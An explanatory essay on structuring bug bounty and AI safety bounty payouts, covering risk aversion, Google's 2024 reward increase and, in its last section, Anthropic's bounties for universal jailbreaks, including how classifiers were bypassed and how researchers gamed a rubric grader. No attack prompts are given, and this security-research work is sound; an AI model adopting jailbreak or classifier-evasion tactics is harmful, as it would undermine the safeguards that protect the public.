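# How to structure bug bounty and safety bounty payouts when serious findings are rare

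## How bounties pay and what uncertainty about payment costs

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders who report security flaws in an organisation's software. Netscape, which made one of the first popular web browsers, pioneered the practice in 1995, according to *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits* (Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues, 2023), which draws on two surveys of bug hunters and 24 interviews. Google, Apple and the US Department of Defense all run such programmes today. AI companies have since added safety bounties, which work the same way but pay for reports of harmful behaviour by an AI system or gaps in its safeguards. The people who search are called researchers, whether they do it for a living or as a hobby. They receive no wage and are paid only for findings, so they can search for a month and earn nothing.

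Earnings are very uneven. Of the 115 people who gave their yearly bounty income in the larger of the two surveys, 90 made less than $30,000 and 12 made $75,000 or more. Some of that gap comes from differences in hours worked, since most respondents hunted for less than 20 hours a week. Google paid 747 researchers $17.1 million in 2025 (TechRadar, 2026), and its top reward is now up to $1.5 million. The average was about $22,900 each, not counting people who searched Google's products and earned nothing.

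### From search to payment

A researcher first chooses a programme. Each programme publishes its scope (the systems that outsiders may test) and usually a bounty table, which lists what it pays for each severity or type of flaw. In the survey by Akgul and colleagues, scope ranked above reward size as a reason for choosing a programme, and many interviewees used scope to estimate how many bugs they might find.

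Under Google's rules in early 2025, the listed reward for a flaw that let an outsider run commands on one of its servers was $101,010 on the most sensitive domains and between $1,337 and $5,000 on low-priority sites. Google paid one and a half times the listed amount for an exceptional report, which came with a proposed fix and an analysis of the root cause, and half for a poor one. It also reduced the amount if, for example, the attack needed a lot of help from the victim. In Google's worked examples, one case of cross-site scripting, a flaw that lets an attacker run code in a visitor's browser, earned $20,000 and another earned $300. A panel chose the final figure, and Google kept the right to pay nothing.

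The programme's staff, or a platform's staff acting for them, then triage the report by checking it and grading its severity, usually as low, medium, high or critical. HackerOne's *Report States* describes the stages on one of the two largest platforms. HackerOne's triagers check a new report first. If they validate it, the customer reviews it and may still change the verdict or the severity. The report then counts as "triaged", meaning that the flaw is real and engineers should fix it. In rare cases the customer later reclassifies a triaged report as a duplicate or as "informative" (accurate, but needing no action). A report closes automatically if it waits more than 30 days for further information from the researcher. A resolved report adds seven points to the researcher's reputation score, an invalid one subtracts five, and spam subtracts ten. Intigriti, a rival platform, uses much the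 same stages.

A researcher can do everything right and still go unpaid if the report is a duplicate. Only the first person to report a flaw normally earns the bounty. HackerOne's definition of a duplicate also covers flaws the customer already knew about and cases where one fix resolves several reports. An outsider can rarely check whether either of these applies. Four of the hunters Akgul and colleagues interviewed said they liked to be added to the original report, even without payment, because it reassured them that the company was not lying.

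HackerOne (2026) reports that about 25% of findings are confirmed as exploitable. At curl, a widely used data transfer tool, the confirmed share fell from more than 15% to under 5% in 2025, according to a post by its founder, Daniel Stenberg, quoted in Computer Weekly's *Vulnerability reports* (2026). *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025), which uses Google's internal records, finds that most reports to the company do not lead to a bug in any product and that the vast majority of newcomers never find one. These figures don't measure a skilled person's chances, because careless and machine-written reports swell the total. Triage is slow because so many reports are invalid. At the software company Elastic, a senior engineer spends 30 to 60 minutes on a typical report, and most analyst time goes to reports that are closed as "informative" or "not applicable",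 according to Elastic's *Agents vs. agents* (2026).

Automation has sped up the checking of reports. *Navigating the AI Wave* (Lee, 2026), by HackerOne's operations chief, says that the company validated 92% of new critical reports within 24 hours in October 2026 and that AI agents now handle close to half of all reports. But AI has also increased competition to report a bug first. In Help Net Security's *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO* (2026), Kara Sprague says that submissions have grown 2.8 times and valid reports 1.9 times since January 2025. She points out that this competition lowers a researcher's chance of payment even if the advertised bounty stays the same.

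### Discovery risk and award risk

Bounty researchers face two risks. Discovery risk is the risk that they search and find nothing that qualifies, which they weigh when deciding whether to search at all. Award risk arises once they have found a genuine flaw and must decide what to do with it, because the program may reject the finding, downgrade it, rule it a duplicate or pay late.

On discovery risk, five of the 24 interviewees in the study by Akgul and colleagues said that uncertainty kept them from hunting full time. One thought it was possible to earn more than $150,000 a year but would not live on such irregular payments. Three others chose programmes by what they paid for low and medium flaws, mainly because they thought they were unlikely to find a more critical one, so the top rewards matter very little to them. Three specialists in severe bugs cared mostly about the large rewards.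 These numbers are small, and the study interviewed only people who already hunt. It therefore missed anyone whom the odds had put off altogether, and probably understates how much discovery risk deters people.

Award risk drew stronger complaints. Survey respondents ranked slow or missing replies as the worst problem in bug hunting, followed by rewards lower than they had expected. Sixteen of the 24 interviewees recalled disagreeing with a company's evaluation of a bug. Two said they may keep quiet about a possible flaw to avoid an argument over scope, and one said that exploiting bugs looks more attractive after a frustrating dispute. Two or three people are too few to generalise from, but if serious flaws are rare, losing even a few reports this way could leave a sponsor unaware of a large share of them.

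A sponsor can reduce award risk considerably without spending more on bounties by answering quickly and stating in advance what it will pay. The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026) reports that GitHub gave this as one reason for replacing its payment ranges with fixed sums in July 2026. Discovery risk is harder to remove because it comes from the rarity of the flaws, so the sponsor can only decide who bears it.

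### What an uncertain bounty is worth

To estimate the cost of uncertain payment, suppose a researcher earns $100,000 a year from other work and has a 5% chance each year of finding a flaw that pays $1 million. The $1 million is realistic given Google's top reward, but the 5% is an assumption.

The expected payment is the average of the possible payments, each weighted by its probability. If the payment is x₁ with probability p₁, x₂ with probability p₂ and so on, then

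E = p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + …

Here that is 0.05 × $1,000,000 + 0.95 × $0 = $50,000. Variance measures how widely the payments spread around that average:

Var = p₁(x₁ − E)² + p₂(x₂ − E)² + …

For the million-dollar bounty, the variance is 0.05 × 950,000² + 0.95 × 50,000², or 47.5 billion. Its square root, the standard deviation, is easier to interpret because it is in dollars. The standard deviation is about $218,000, more than four times the expected payment.

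Neither number gives what the chance is worth to the person who holds it. That is the certainty equivalent, the sure sum that the person would accept in its place. To calculate it one needs a utility function u, which turns money into satisfaction. If W is other income, the certainty equivalent CE solves

u(W + CE) = p₁u(W + x₁) + p₂u(W + x₂) + …

A common choice for u is the natural logarithm, which goes back to the St Petersburg game, a puzzle that *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) likens to bug hunting. A pot starts at $2 and doubles each time a coin lands heads, and the player takes the pot at the first tails. The average winnings have no upper limit, yet hardly anyone would pay much to play. Daniel Bernoulli proposed in 1738 that people value money by its logarithm, so that going from $100,000 to $200,000 feels as good as going from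 $200,000 to $400,000. Someone who values money this way is risk-averse, because each extra dollar adds less value than the one before.

For the researcher with logarithmic utility, the sum runs as follows:

0.95 × ln(100,000) + 0.05 × ln(1,100,000) = 11.6328

A sure income of e^11.6328, or about $112,700, gives the same satisfaction. Subtracting the $100,000 of other income leaves a certainty equivalent of about $12,700. The sponsor expects to pay $50,000 for something the researcher values at about a quarter of that.

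Now let the sponsor split the money differently, with $25,000 for sure and a 5% chance of a further $500,000. The expected payment is still $25,000 + 0.05 × $500,000 = $50,000. Total income is $125,000 in the ordinary case and $625,000 in the lucky one:

0.95 × ln(125,000) + 0.05 × ln(625,000) = 11.8165

That matches a sure income of about $135,500, so the certainty equivalent is about $35,500.

Or suppose ten such researchers keep the million-dollar bounty but agree to share all winnings equally. If their chances are independent, nobody finds anything in 59.9% of years. Exactly one succeeds in 31.5% of years, which brings each member $100,000. Two succeed in 7.5%, which brings each $200,000, and three or more succeed in about 1.2%. The average logarithm of income over these cases is 11.8295, which corresponds to a sure income of about $137,200 and a certainty equivalent of about $37,200.

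| Arrangement | Expected payment | Standard deviation | Chance of earning nothing | Certainty equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% chance of $1 million | $50,000 | $218,000 | 95% | $12,700 |
| $25,000 for sure and a 5% chance of $500,000 | $50,000 | $109,000 | none | $35,500 |
| Ten researchers share all $1 million bounties | $50,000 | $69,000 | 60% | $37,200 |

The sponsor's expected cost per researcher is the same in every row. If the sponsor raised only the bounty and the chance stayed at 5%, the single prize would have to reach about $43 million before this researcher liked it as much as the part-guaranteed offer.

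The result depends heavily on W, the researcher's other income. The original million-dollar chance is worth only about $4,300 to someone with $20,000 of other income, and about $35,300 to someone with $1 million. So a pure bounty suits people who are already financially comfortable. It also leaves the risk with the researcher, who is less able to bear it than the company, since one bounty more or less makes little difference to a company that pays out many millions a year.

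### The condition for taking part

A researcher who weighs these things up will search only if the certainty equivalent exceeds the cost of searching:

CE > c

where c is the money value of the time, tools and computing that the search takes. If a year of spare-time hunting costs $20,000 by this measure, the single bounty fails the test at $12,700, even though its expected payment is two and a half times the cost. The other two arrangements pass.

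Economic models of bounties often leave out risk aversion. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) builds on an earlier model in which friendly researchers race criminal hackers to each serious bug. Researchers join if the expected reward, minus the effort of searching, covers a separate participation cost, such as the time it takes to build a working demonstration of the flaw. Each new entrant reduces the others' expected share of the same prize, so researchers keep joining until the last one is indifferent between joining and staying out. In the paper's main calibration, raising the participation cost shrinks the pool of experts from about 26 to about 9. But the model assumes that researchers care only about their average payoff. If they had logarithmic utility, the same bounty would support a smaller pool, because some would drop out even though the average payoff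 still favoured staying.

Researchers can reduce the variance in their earnings by working on many programmes at once, which Maillart and colleagues compare to diversifying a portfolio. Their data come from 35 programmes on HackerOne. Within one programme, the probability of a researcher reaching the k-th bounty falls roughly as k^−1.85 while the cumulative reward grows only as k^1.40, so their product, the expected payoff, declines as k^−0.45. Across all programmes together, the expected payoff rises slowly, as k^0.19. On these numbers, moving between programmes also pays better on average, so even a researcher indifferent to risk would do it, and the habit is not in itself evidence of risk aversion. Maillart and colleagues could not observe what researchers spent on searching.

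The condition CE > c assumes that nobody collects without searching. If the $25,000 arrives regardless, searching adds only $35,500 − $25,000, or about $10,500, which is less than the $12,700 it adds under the single bounty. The problem is worse in the ten-way pool, where a member who stops searching still shares in what the other nine find and gives up only about $3,900 a year in certainty-equivalent terms. Guarantees and pools bring people in, but they weaken the reason to search unless someone checks that participants are doing the work.

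The same arithmetic applies to award risk, the chance that the company refuses to pay for a genuine flaw, and the loss is much larger once a researcher has found one. Suppose the risk is 20%. For a person still deciding whether to search, it cuts the overall chance of payment from 5% to 4% and the certainty equivalent from about $12,700 to $10,100. For a person who has already found the flaw, it turns a sure $1 million into a gamble worth about $581,000. A buyer's offer of $600,000 in cash is then more attractive than the bounty, even though the bounty pays $800,000 on average. A sponsor therefore benefits most from a reputation for paying reliably when a researcher has a serious flaw to report.

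### Why long odds can attract

All of this rests on people treating a 5% chance as a 5% chance, and there is good evidence that they often don't. Kahneman and Tversky, in *Prospect Theory* (1979), offered 72 people a choice between one chance in a thousand of winning 5,000 Israeli pounds and a sure 5 pounds. The two are worth the same on average, and 72% took the gamble. In a later paper, *Advances in Prospect Theory* (1992), they found that the median subject valued a 5% chance of $100 at $14, nearly three times its average of $5. To describe such choices they replaced each probability p of a gain with a decision weight:

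w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

with γ estimated at 0.61. This gives a 5% chance the weight of about 13%. They also let the value of a gain x grow as x^0.88, a much gentler curve than the logarithm, and measured it from the person's present position without adding other income.

Those formulas reverse the ranking of the three arrangements. The single million-dollar bounty has a certainty equivalent of about $100,000, twice its expected payment, compared with about $80,000 for the part-guaranteed offer and about $53,000 for the ten-way pool. A sponsor who believed the 1992 estimates would put all its money into the largest prize it could advertise, while one who believed Bernoulli would do nearly the opposite.

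Results from a $100 laboratory gamble may not carry over to a million-dollar bounty. The 1992 subjects were 25 graduate students who were told the odds, which bug hunters never are. Hertwig, Barron, Weber and Erev, in *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), found that people who learn about a gamble by sampling it tend to choose as if they gave rare outcomes too little weight, partly because many of them never see the rare outcome. Bug hunters could easily do the same. A researcher with a true 5% chance of a bounty each year has a slightly better than even chance of going 13 years without one, and would probably decide long before then that the odds were hopeless. Newcomers may instead overestimate their chances, because they hear about the winners and have no record of their own.

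Bug hunters may also overrate their skill. Camerer and Lovallo's experiments in *Overconfidence and Excess Entry* (1999) found that people entered a competition more readily when their own skill would decide the ranking than when chance would. Overconfidence could also explain the steady flow of newcomers to Google's programme, most of whom never find a bug. Wang and colleagues' explanation is that many are "incidental" researchers who notice something odd while using a Google product and report it. These people spent no time searching for bugs, so their reports aren't evidence that they misjudged their chances.

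Respondents to the survey by Akgul and colleagues ranked learning and enjoyment just behind money among the benefits of bug hunting. For someone who would hunt bugs for fun anyway, c is close to zero, so almost any prize is enough.

Independent inventors are probably the closest well-studied parallel. In *The Return to Independent Invention* (2003), Åstebro followed 1,091 Canadian inventions and found that only 7 to 9% reached the market. Of the 75 that did, 60% lost money, and six earned returns above 1,400%. Investing in all of them would have returned about 11.4% a year, less than the long-run return on other high-risk investments. People kept inventing despite these returns, so strong risk aversion seems unlikely. The paper's subtitle suggests optimism, a taste for risk and a taste for skewed payoffs as possible explanations. These lead to different advice for a sponsor, because an optimist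 may leave after learning the odds from experience, whereas somebody who likes long odds will stay.

So theory alone does not settle whether variance attracts or deters researchers. The answer depends on how quickly extra money loses value to them, what they believe about their own odds, and how much they enjoy the hunt, none of which a sponsor can observe. It also depends on whom the sponsor needs. A programme that wants thousands of routine reports has to suit the typical researcher, while one that wants a single catastrophic flaw may need only a few very capable people. If those few have well-paid jobs and don't want to gamble, it matters little whether everyone else does. Evidence from real programmes helps, but it rarely isolates the effect of variance. For instance, Wang and colleagues found more reports of the most serious flaws after Google raised its top rewards in 2024, but the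 change had raised both the average payment and the spread.

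## Google's 2024 reward increase for its most serious bugs

In July 2024 Google roughly tripled the top reward in its main bug bounty programme, and its records from before and after are probably the best evidence on the effects of such an increase. The rewards had hardly changed since 2013. Google had offered at most $31,337 for a flaw that let an outsider run commands on one of its servers. From 11 July it offered $101,010 for such a flaw on its most sensitive sites, or $151,515 with the bonus for an exceptional report. Two Google engineers, Sam Erb and Krzysztof Kotowicz, said the company raised rewards because its systems had become more secure and bugs were therefore taking much longer to find, as quoted in TechRadar's *Google reveals major increase in bug bounty rewards*.

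Google raised rewards most for its highest-priority sites. The reward for the same flaw on an ordinary Google site rose from $31,337 to $75,000, while on the lowest-priority sites it stayed at $1,337 to $5,000.

### Bug counts before and after

Wang, Kotowicz and colleagues studied 957 bugs that 487 researchers reported between January 2023 and December 2024, which covers 18 months before the increase and six after it. They counted distinct vulnerabilities, so duplicates and reports that identified no vulnerability don't inflate the totals. They also left out bugs from live hacking events and Google's research grants so the results would reflect the full population of researchers. Several events and grants after the increase may have drawn top researchers away from ordinary bug hunting, so the estimates are probably too low.

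The comparison group was two Google programmes whose bounty tables had not changed, one for the abuse of Google's products and one for open-source software. Together they received 367 bugs from 199 researchers. Their monthly count rose only from 14.9 to 16.5, with no significant change in any type of bug, while the main programme's rose from roughly 37 to 50.

A simple comparison of averages can mislead if the count was already climbing. Wang and colleagues therefore also used a regression discontinuity design, which fits one straight line to the months before the change and another to the months after, then checks whether the two lines meet:

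Y = α + β₀T + β₁D + β₂DT + ε

Here Y is the number of bugs in a month and T is the number of months since July 2024, negative for earlier months. D is 0 before July 2024 and 1 from then on, and ε is random variation. The jump in July is β₁, and the change in slope is β₂. Attributing the jump to the higher rewards assumes that the count would otherwise have continued smoothly through July. The change in slope matters because a serious bug can take months to find, so extra effort in July might not produce anything until the autumn.

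The estimated jump for all bugs was 13 a month, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −2.5 to 28.6. The result for bugs on top-tier sites was much clearer, with a jump of two a month and a further rise of about half a bug each month. High-merit reports, which reviewers had marked as exceptional, did not clearly jump in July, but their monthly growth increased by 1.2, as would be expected if researchers needed time to find good bugs. The trend line after the increase has only six points, so one or two unusual months could change its slope considerably.

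The top-tier averages work out to six bugs in the first 18 months (0.33 a month) and 20 in the last six (3.33 a month). If these bugs had arrived independently and at a constant rate, the chance of 20 or more of the 26 falling in the last six months would be about one in 25 million. They aren't fully independent, since one person can find several with the same technique, but luck is still a poor explanation for the increase.

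Other changes at Google are a more serious worry. In October 2024 the company gave its cloud products a separate programme with similar rewards, and Google (2025) reports that the new grading put more than 150 of those products in the top two reward tiers. That alone could have produced more top-tier bugs. Wang and colleagues kept the two programmes together in their main analysis, then repeated it without any cloud bugs, which left 500 bugs from 266 researchers. The increase in the total disappeared, but the increases in top-tier bugs and high-merit reports remained, so the evidence for an effect on these is much stronger than for an effect on the total.

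Google also changed the table's columns in July. The old top column covered applications through which an attacker could take over a Google account, and the new one covers the most sensitive domains and any flaw with global impact. If reviewers applied the top-tier label more freely after July, relabelling explains part of the tenfold rise. It can't explain all of it, because high-merit reports nearly quadrupled and that grade doesn't depend on the site.

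Wang and colleagues also had no measure of how many bugs there were to find, which changes whenever Google releases new code. Google raised other rewards in the same year. It announced in April that its programme for mobile apps was increasing some rewards up to tenfold, and it raised the top reward for a single flaw in the Chrome browser to $250,000. These increases might have drawn researchers away from the main programme or brought new people to Google, so it isn't obvious which way they bias the result.

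### Why the elasticities differ so much

Elasticity is the percentage change in the number of bugs divided by the percentage change in the reward. At an elasticity of 0.2, doubling the reward brings 20% more bugs. The estimates range from about that level to more than 7:

| Group of bugs | Per month before | Per month after | Change | Elasticity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All bugs | about 37 | about 50 | about 35% | 0.21 | 0.09 to 0.45 |
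| High or critical severity | about 10 | about 16 | about 54% | 0.26 | 0.08 to 0.65 |
| High-merit reports | 1.5 | 5.7 | 278% | 2.16 | 0.70 to 9.00 |
| Top-tier sites | 0.33 | 3.33 | 900% | 7.24 | 2.20 to 32.44 |

The monthly figures in the first two rows follow from the study's totals and shares. The last two intervals overlap, so the reward increase may not have had a larger effect on top-tier bugs than on high-merit reports.

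The top-tier elasticity is so high mainly because the count started close to zero. Three extra bugs a month is a 900% increase from a base of a third of a bug a month. Severe bugs rose by more, about 5.6 a month, but from a base of ten, so the percentage increase is modest. The elasticity of 0.26 for severe bugs also implies that their average payment roughly tripled, whereas the average for top-tier bugs rose by 124%.

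The groups also overlap, since one bug can belong to all of them. Tier depends on the site where the bug is, severity on how damaging the attack would be, and merit on the quality of the report. Google raised its rewards mostly for bugs on top-tier sites, which gave researchers a reason to move to those sites. A severe bug on a low-priority site earned little more than before. Merit is perhaps the easiest of the three to improve, since a researcher can write a better report about the same bug. Wang and colleagues add that researchers may already have been finding most of the easy bugs they could, which would leave more room to increase the number of hard bugs found.

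The reward in the ratio is the average amount that Google actually paid per bug. The bounty table sets only a ceiling. According to Google's *Our Rewards Philosophy*, senior security staff meet every week to decide payments, starting with the most dangerous attack they can think of for each flaw. Bonuses and deductions then change the amount. The average top-tier bug earned $7,417 before the increase and $16,626 after it, far below $101,010. Using the average makes sense because a researcher deciding where to search presumably cares more about the likely payment than the ceiling.

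But average payments also depend on which bugs people happen to find. In the two comparison programmes, the average rose by 76%, from $1,783 to $3,142, although Google had not changed their reward tables. For the top tier, the listed maximum rose by 222%, and dividing by that figure instead of the rise in average payments gives an elasticity of about 4.

The interval around 7.24 is wide because it is based on six early bugs. Wang and colleagues drew 500 random samples from their data, with replacement, and recalculated the elasticity each time. A sample with only two or three of the early bugs makes the later increase look enormous. Even the bottom of the interval is above 1, so the number of top-tier bugs very likely rose by a larger percentage than the payments for them. But the figure is no use for forecasting, because taken literally it means that doubling payments again would bring Google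 about eight times as many top-tier bugs. The data also end before AI tools changed bug hunting. SecurityWeek reports that this change led Google to overhaul its Chrome and Android programmes in 2026.

A sponsor may find the cost per extra bug more useful. Google's monthly spending on top-tier bugs rose from about $2,500 to about $55,400, and it received three more such bugs a month. If the higher rewards caused the whole increase in bugs, each extra one cost about $17,600. That figure excludes the higher payments on other sites, but it is still low for a flaw in one of the company's most sensitive systems.

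### Who found the extra bugs

Wang and colleagues separated veterans, who had reported to the programme before the increase, from newcomers, whose first report came after it. (Their records begin in 2018, so a few "newcomers" may be people returning after a long break.) Veterans found fewer bugs in total after the increase, but some decline is normal because people leave or run out of ideas, and the drop was no larger than in earlier six-month periods. However, they found more top-tier bugs and wrote more high-merit reports than before July. It seems that at least some veterans could have found top-tier bugs all along, and started looking for them once the pay justified the effort.

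The number of newcomers hardly changed, and the number who found at least one bug in their first six months rose a little. The main change was that the best newcomers found more, and this increase came from a group of them rather than one exceptional person. They may have been more skilled than earlier newcomers, worked harder because the pay was better, or moved over from other companies' programmes. It isn't possible to tell which from Google's records.

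The pattern fits a division into incidental and professional researchers. Incidental researchers come across bugs while using Google's products. They need a reward large enough to make writing a report worthwhile, but raising it further makes little difference to them. Professional researchers treat bounties as a major source of income and can choose where to search. Most participants are incidental, so the total number of newcomers barely changes even when professionals respond strongly. Wang and colleagues inferred the two types from the results because they had no information on anyone's job or hours.

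To separate the effect of a larger top reward from that of higher average pay, Google would have had to cut its other rewards enough to keep the average payment the same.

### Ordinary bugs and the pull of other programmes

Other companies' bounty programmes also show a weak response for ordinary bugs. In *Hacking for good*, Sridhar and Ng (2021) estimated an elasticity of between 0.1 and 0.2 at the median for programmes on HackerOne, where Ng worked. They used more than 3,800 monthly observations of public and private programmes from August 2014 to January 2020. Simply comparing bounties with report counts would be unreliable, because a company might raise its bounties when reports fall. They tried to correct for this with statistical instruments, including earlier values of their variables and a record of major public data breaches. They couldn't account for severity or scope, and the median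 bounty was $800, so their result mostly applies to routine bugs, for which it is close to Google's 0.21.

Maillart and colleagues offer a reason why more money might do so little. In the St Petersburg game, every possible toss adds the same amount to the expected winnings. But within a single HackerOne programme, the odds of a further find fall faster than the earnings rise. On the researchers' fitted curves, the expected payoff at a tenth bounty is about a third of that at the first. Unlike Bernoulli's gambler, a bug hunter must also spend hours searching on every attempt and is free to leave at any point.

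It often makes sense for a researcher to leave a programme, since the expected payoff keeps rising slowly for someone who moves between programmes. Maillart and colleagues think this is because each researcher has particular skills and habits of thought, which soon stop turning up new bugs in the same software. Someone with different habits can then find what the first person missed. In their data, doubling the number of researchers in a programme slightly more than doubled the number of bugs found. They advise sponsors to focus on recruiting new people instead of keeping those who have already done well.

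Google's veterans found more top-tier bugs after years in the same programme, which looks like a counterexample, but the two findings are compatible if the veterans had mostly ignored the top tier until 2024. Their odds of finding bugs there would not yet have fallen, and the higher rewards would have worked much like the launch of a new programme. The effect should then fade as researchers search this new area, but six months of data is too little to tell. On HackerOne, discoveries in a typical programme fell with time since launch as t^−0.4, so the tenth week brought about 40% as many bugs as the first.

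Some of the extra effort may have been diverted from other companies' programmes. Maillart and colleagues found that each additional programme launched in a month was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports to each existing programme. Sridhar and Ng object that the causation could run the other way, with companies joining because they see existing programmes doing well, and in their own larger dataset new programmes had no significant effect. If Maillart and colleagues are right, some of the extra bugs reported to Google would otherwise have been reported to other companies. Google would still have got what it paid for, but software in general would be less secure than Google's figures suggest.

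### How much the top of the table matters to researchers

Many bug hunters pay little attention to the largest reward a programme offers. Seven of the 24 people Akgul and colleagues interviewed thought a bounty table was a poor guide to what they would earn. They expected their income to depend more on how many bugs they could find, on bonuses for good reports, and on the chance of being paid again for breaking a failed fix. One preferred a programme without very large payouts because they knew it well and could submit more bugs. Another would consider the rewards for severe flaws only when planning to stay with a programme for a long time. The three interviewees who chose programmes by their low and medium rewards reasoned in much the same way. Google's increase from $31,337 to $101,010 would probably make little difference to such people.

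These considerations scored close together in the larger survey. Akgul and colleagues turned 159 people's ratings into a score π for each factor, where the probability that someone prefers factor j to factor k is πⱼ / (πⱼ + πₖ). Scope scored 0.156 and expected reward 0.120, so a respondent would prefer scope about 57% of the time. The bounty table scored 0.117, almost the same as expected reward. So money matters a lot to these hunters, but a sponsor with a limited budget might attract just as many of them by opening more of its systems to testing.

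Researchers also have to consider whether they would get the top reward for a bug that deserved it. Most interviewees recalled disagreements, usually about whether a flaw was real, how severe it was, whether it was a duplicate, or whether they could publish it. Eight said that programme managers had misunderstood reports, in some cases because the managers lacked technical knowledge. Five suspected companies of tricking researchers to avoid paying. One of them said this happened all the time: the company asks for more information, fixes the bug in the meantime, lowers the severity, pays less than expected and stops replying. These accounts come only from the researchers' side. Another interviewee admitted to sometimes submitting out-of-scope flaws after forgetting to read the rules.

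A platform can mediate a dispute but generally cannot overrule the company. Eight interviewees were negative about mediation and five were positive. Those who found it useful said it helped a manager without technical training understand what a bug could do. Four thought platforms favour the companies, which are their paying customers.

Google can't tell from its records how much such doubts hurt the company, because the records begin only when a report arrives. But the 2024 table put more money at stake in each decision. The old table listed a single reward of $13,337 for bypassing an important security control to expose data in the most sensitive applications. The new one pays up to $50,000 if the data are especially sensitive personal information, $31,337 if they are other personal or confidential information, and $13,337 for anything else. A researcher who disagrees with the panel about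 what kind of data a flaw exposed could now be arguing over more than $36,000.

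## Anthropic's graded payments for universal jailbreaks

Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models, offers bounties for universal jailbreaks, which are broader than the single bugs priced in Google's bounty table. A universal jailbreak is one method that gets Claude to answer a whole list of questions it should refuse. Very few people find one, so in most of its rounds Anthropic has also paid for methods that work on only part of the list.

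### What makes a jailbreak universal

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model that gets past its safeguards. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls a jailbreak universal if it reliably draws out detailed, specific answers to the vast majority of questions in a dangerous field. Anthropic is most concerned about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Someone with a universal jailbreak for one of these fields can, in effect, use the model in that field without safeguards.

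A single failure of the safeguards matters much less than a universal jailbreak, because an amateur trying to make such a weapon needs help with many steps in a row and can't tell a correct answer from a wrong one. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified process in which an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. With ten independent steps, the chance of getting detailed answers to all ten is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. This is only a rough guide, because real steps aren't independent or equally hard, and a person missing two of the ten answers might find them elsewhere.

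Universal jailbreaks are rare partly because the method has to work on the hardest question as well as the easiest. In the 2024 round, more than 30 reports had a substantial answer to the easiest of ten questions, but only four had one to the hardest. Anthropic also screens conversations with classifiers, separate AI systems that stop an answer when they detect dangerous content, and methods that get past the classifiers often make the answers worse. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested two such methods on a set of very hard science questions, and Claude's score fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and to 32.3% with the other.

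### Payment by the question in 2024

Anthropic announced this round in August 2024, with rewards of up to $15,000. It received 800 applications and invited 405 people, from university professors to newcomers, through HackerOne. Sharma and colleagues count 183 of them as active, meaning they sent at least 15 prompts and the classifiers blocked at least three of their prompts.

All researchers had the same ten questions, and the reward rose with the number answered. Sharma and colleagues graded the answers with rubrics. They put each question to a version of Claude without safeguards and turned its answers into a list of the key points a useful answer would contain. A language model then checked how many of these points appeared in the researcher's answer. The answer passed if it scored at least half as much as the average answer from the version without safeguards. For most of the round, researchers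 could submit once, learn which answers had passed, and try once more.

Nobody got all ten answers past that threshold. Anthropic set aside reports that were off topic, inapplicable or replaced by later versions, which left 85 of the 113. Nine of those answered more than six questions. When Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report answered more than five. One report had seemed to answer every question, but it relied on a mistake in how Anthropic had installed the classifiers.

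Anthropic still paid out $95,000, including almost $3,000 in $50 payments for answering a survey. If it had rewarded only full success, it would have paid nothing, but it would have learned only that nobody had won. Instead it got a large set of near misses to compare defences with. On a sample of the researchers' prompts, the unguarded model gave a harmful answer 16% of the time. Claude's ordinary safety training reduced that to 14%, and adding an input and an output classifier reduced it to 0.5%.

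Partial payment also gives researchers a reason to keep going. Someone who has cracked three questions can already submit that result for payment, and a smaller but more likely payment makes the search worth more to a risk-averse person.

Anthropic hasn't published how much it paid for each number of answers, but the payments probably weren't proportional to that number. At $1,500 a question, the nine reports that answered seven or more would have cost at least $94,500, more than the roughly $92,000 Anthropic spent on all jailbreak reports. Either Anthropic paid more per answer for near-complete sets, or it paid less for some of the nine reports for another reason, such as overlap between two reports from the same person.

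### How researchers exploited the rubric

When a sponsor pays for points on a rubric, researchers look for the easiest way to score points. Sharma and colleagues concluded that the most successful reports mainly exploited the grading rather than defeating the classifiers. Many answers covered enough of the rubric to pass but left out the context and detail needed to cause harm. So Anthropic probably spent part of its $95,000 on answers that posed little danger.

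These researchers weren't necessarily cheating, since they met the threshold Anthropic had set. But the threshold also gave them no financial reason to improve an answer that had passed it, because an answer with 51% of the unguarded model's detail counted as much as one with 100%. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that stronger incentives might have led researchers to find more powerful attacks.

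A prize paid only for complete success is less exposed to this kind of gaming. A method that games one question might still game all ten, but the sponsor receives so few claims that it can check each by hand. With 85 partial reports of up to ten answers each, automatic grading is much more tempting.

### The public challenge of February 2025

Anthropic dropped partial payment for its next test, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). For a week from 3 February 2025, anyone could try to get eight questions about chemical weapons past the company's classifiers. Anthropic offered no prize at first. On the third day it offered $10,000 to the first person to succeed on all eight questions and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

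The classifiers held for five days, then four participants cleared every level on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic judged one of their methods universal, a second borderline, and the other two not universal. It had promised $30,000 in prizes and chose to pay another $25,000 to the two who would otherwise have received nothing. One of the four participants was a pair working together, so HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* refers to four teams.

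| | 2024 round | February 2025 challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 183 active | 339 |
| Estimated hours | 4,720 | 3,700 |
| Total paid | $95,000 | $55,000 |
| Average per hour | $20 | $15 |
| Average per participant | $519 | $162 |
| Reports or teams that qualified for payment | more than 30 reports | four teams |

The hourly averages are close, and uncertainty about the hours makes them harder to tell apart. Sharma and colleagues estimated the 2024 hours from usage logs, calibrated against the hours 69 participants reported. Their 90% interval is 3,242 to 7,417 hours, so average pay could have been about $13 to $29 an hour. They also warn that participants may have overstated their hours.

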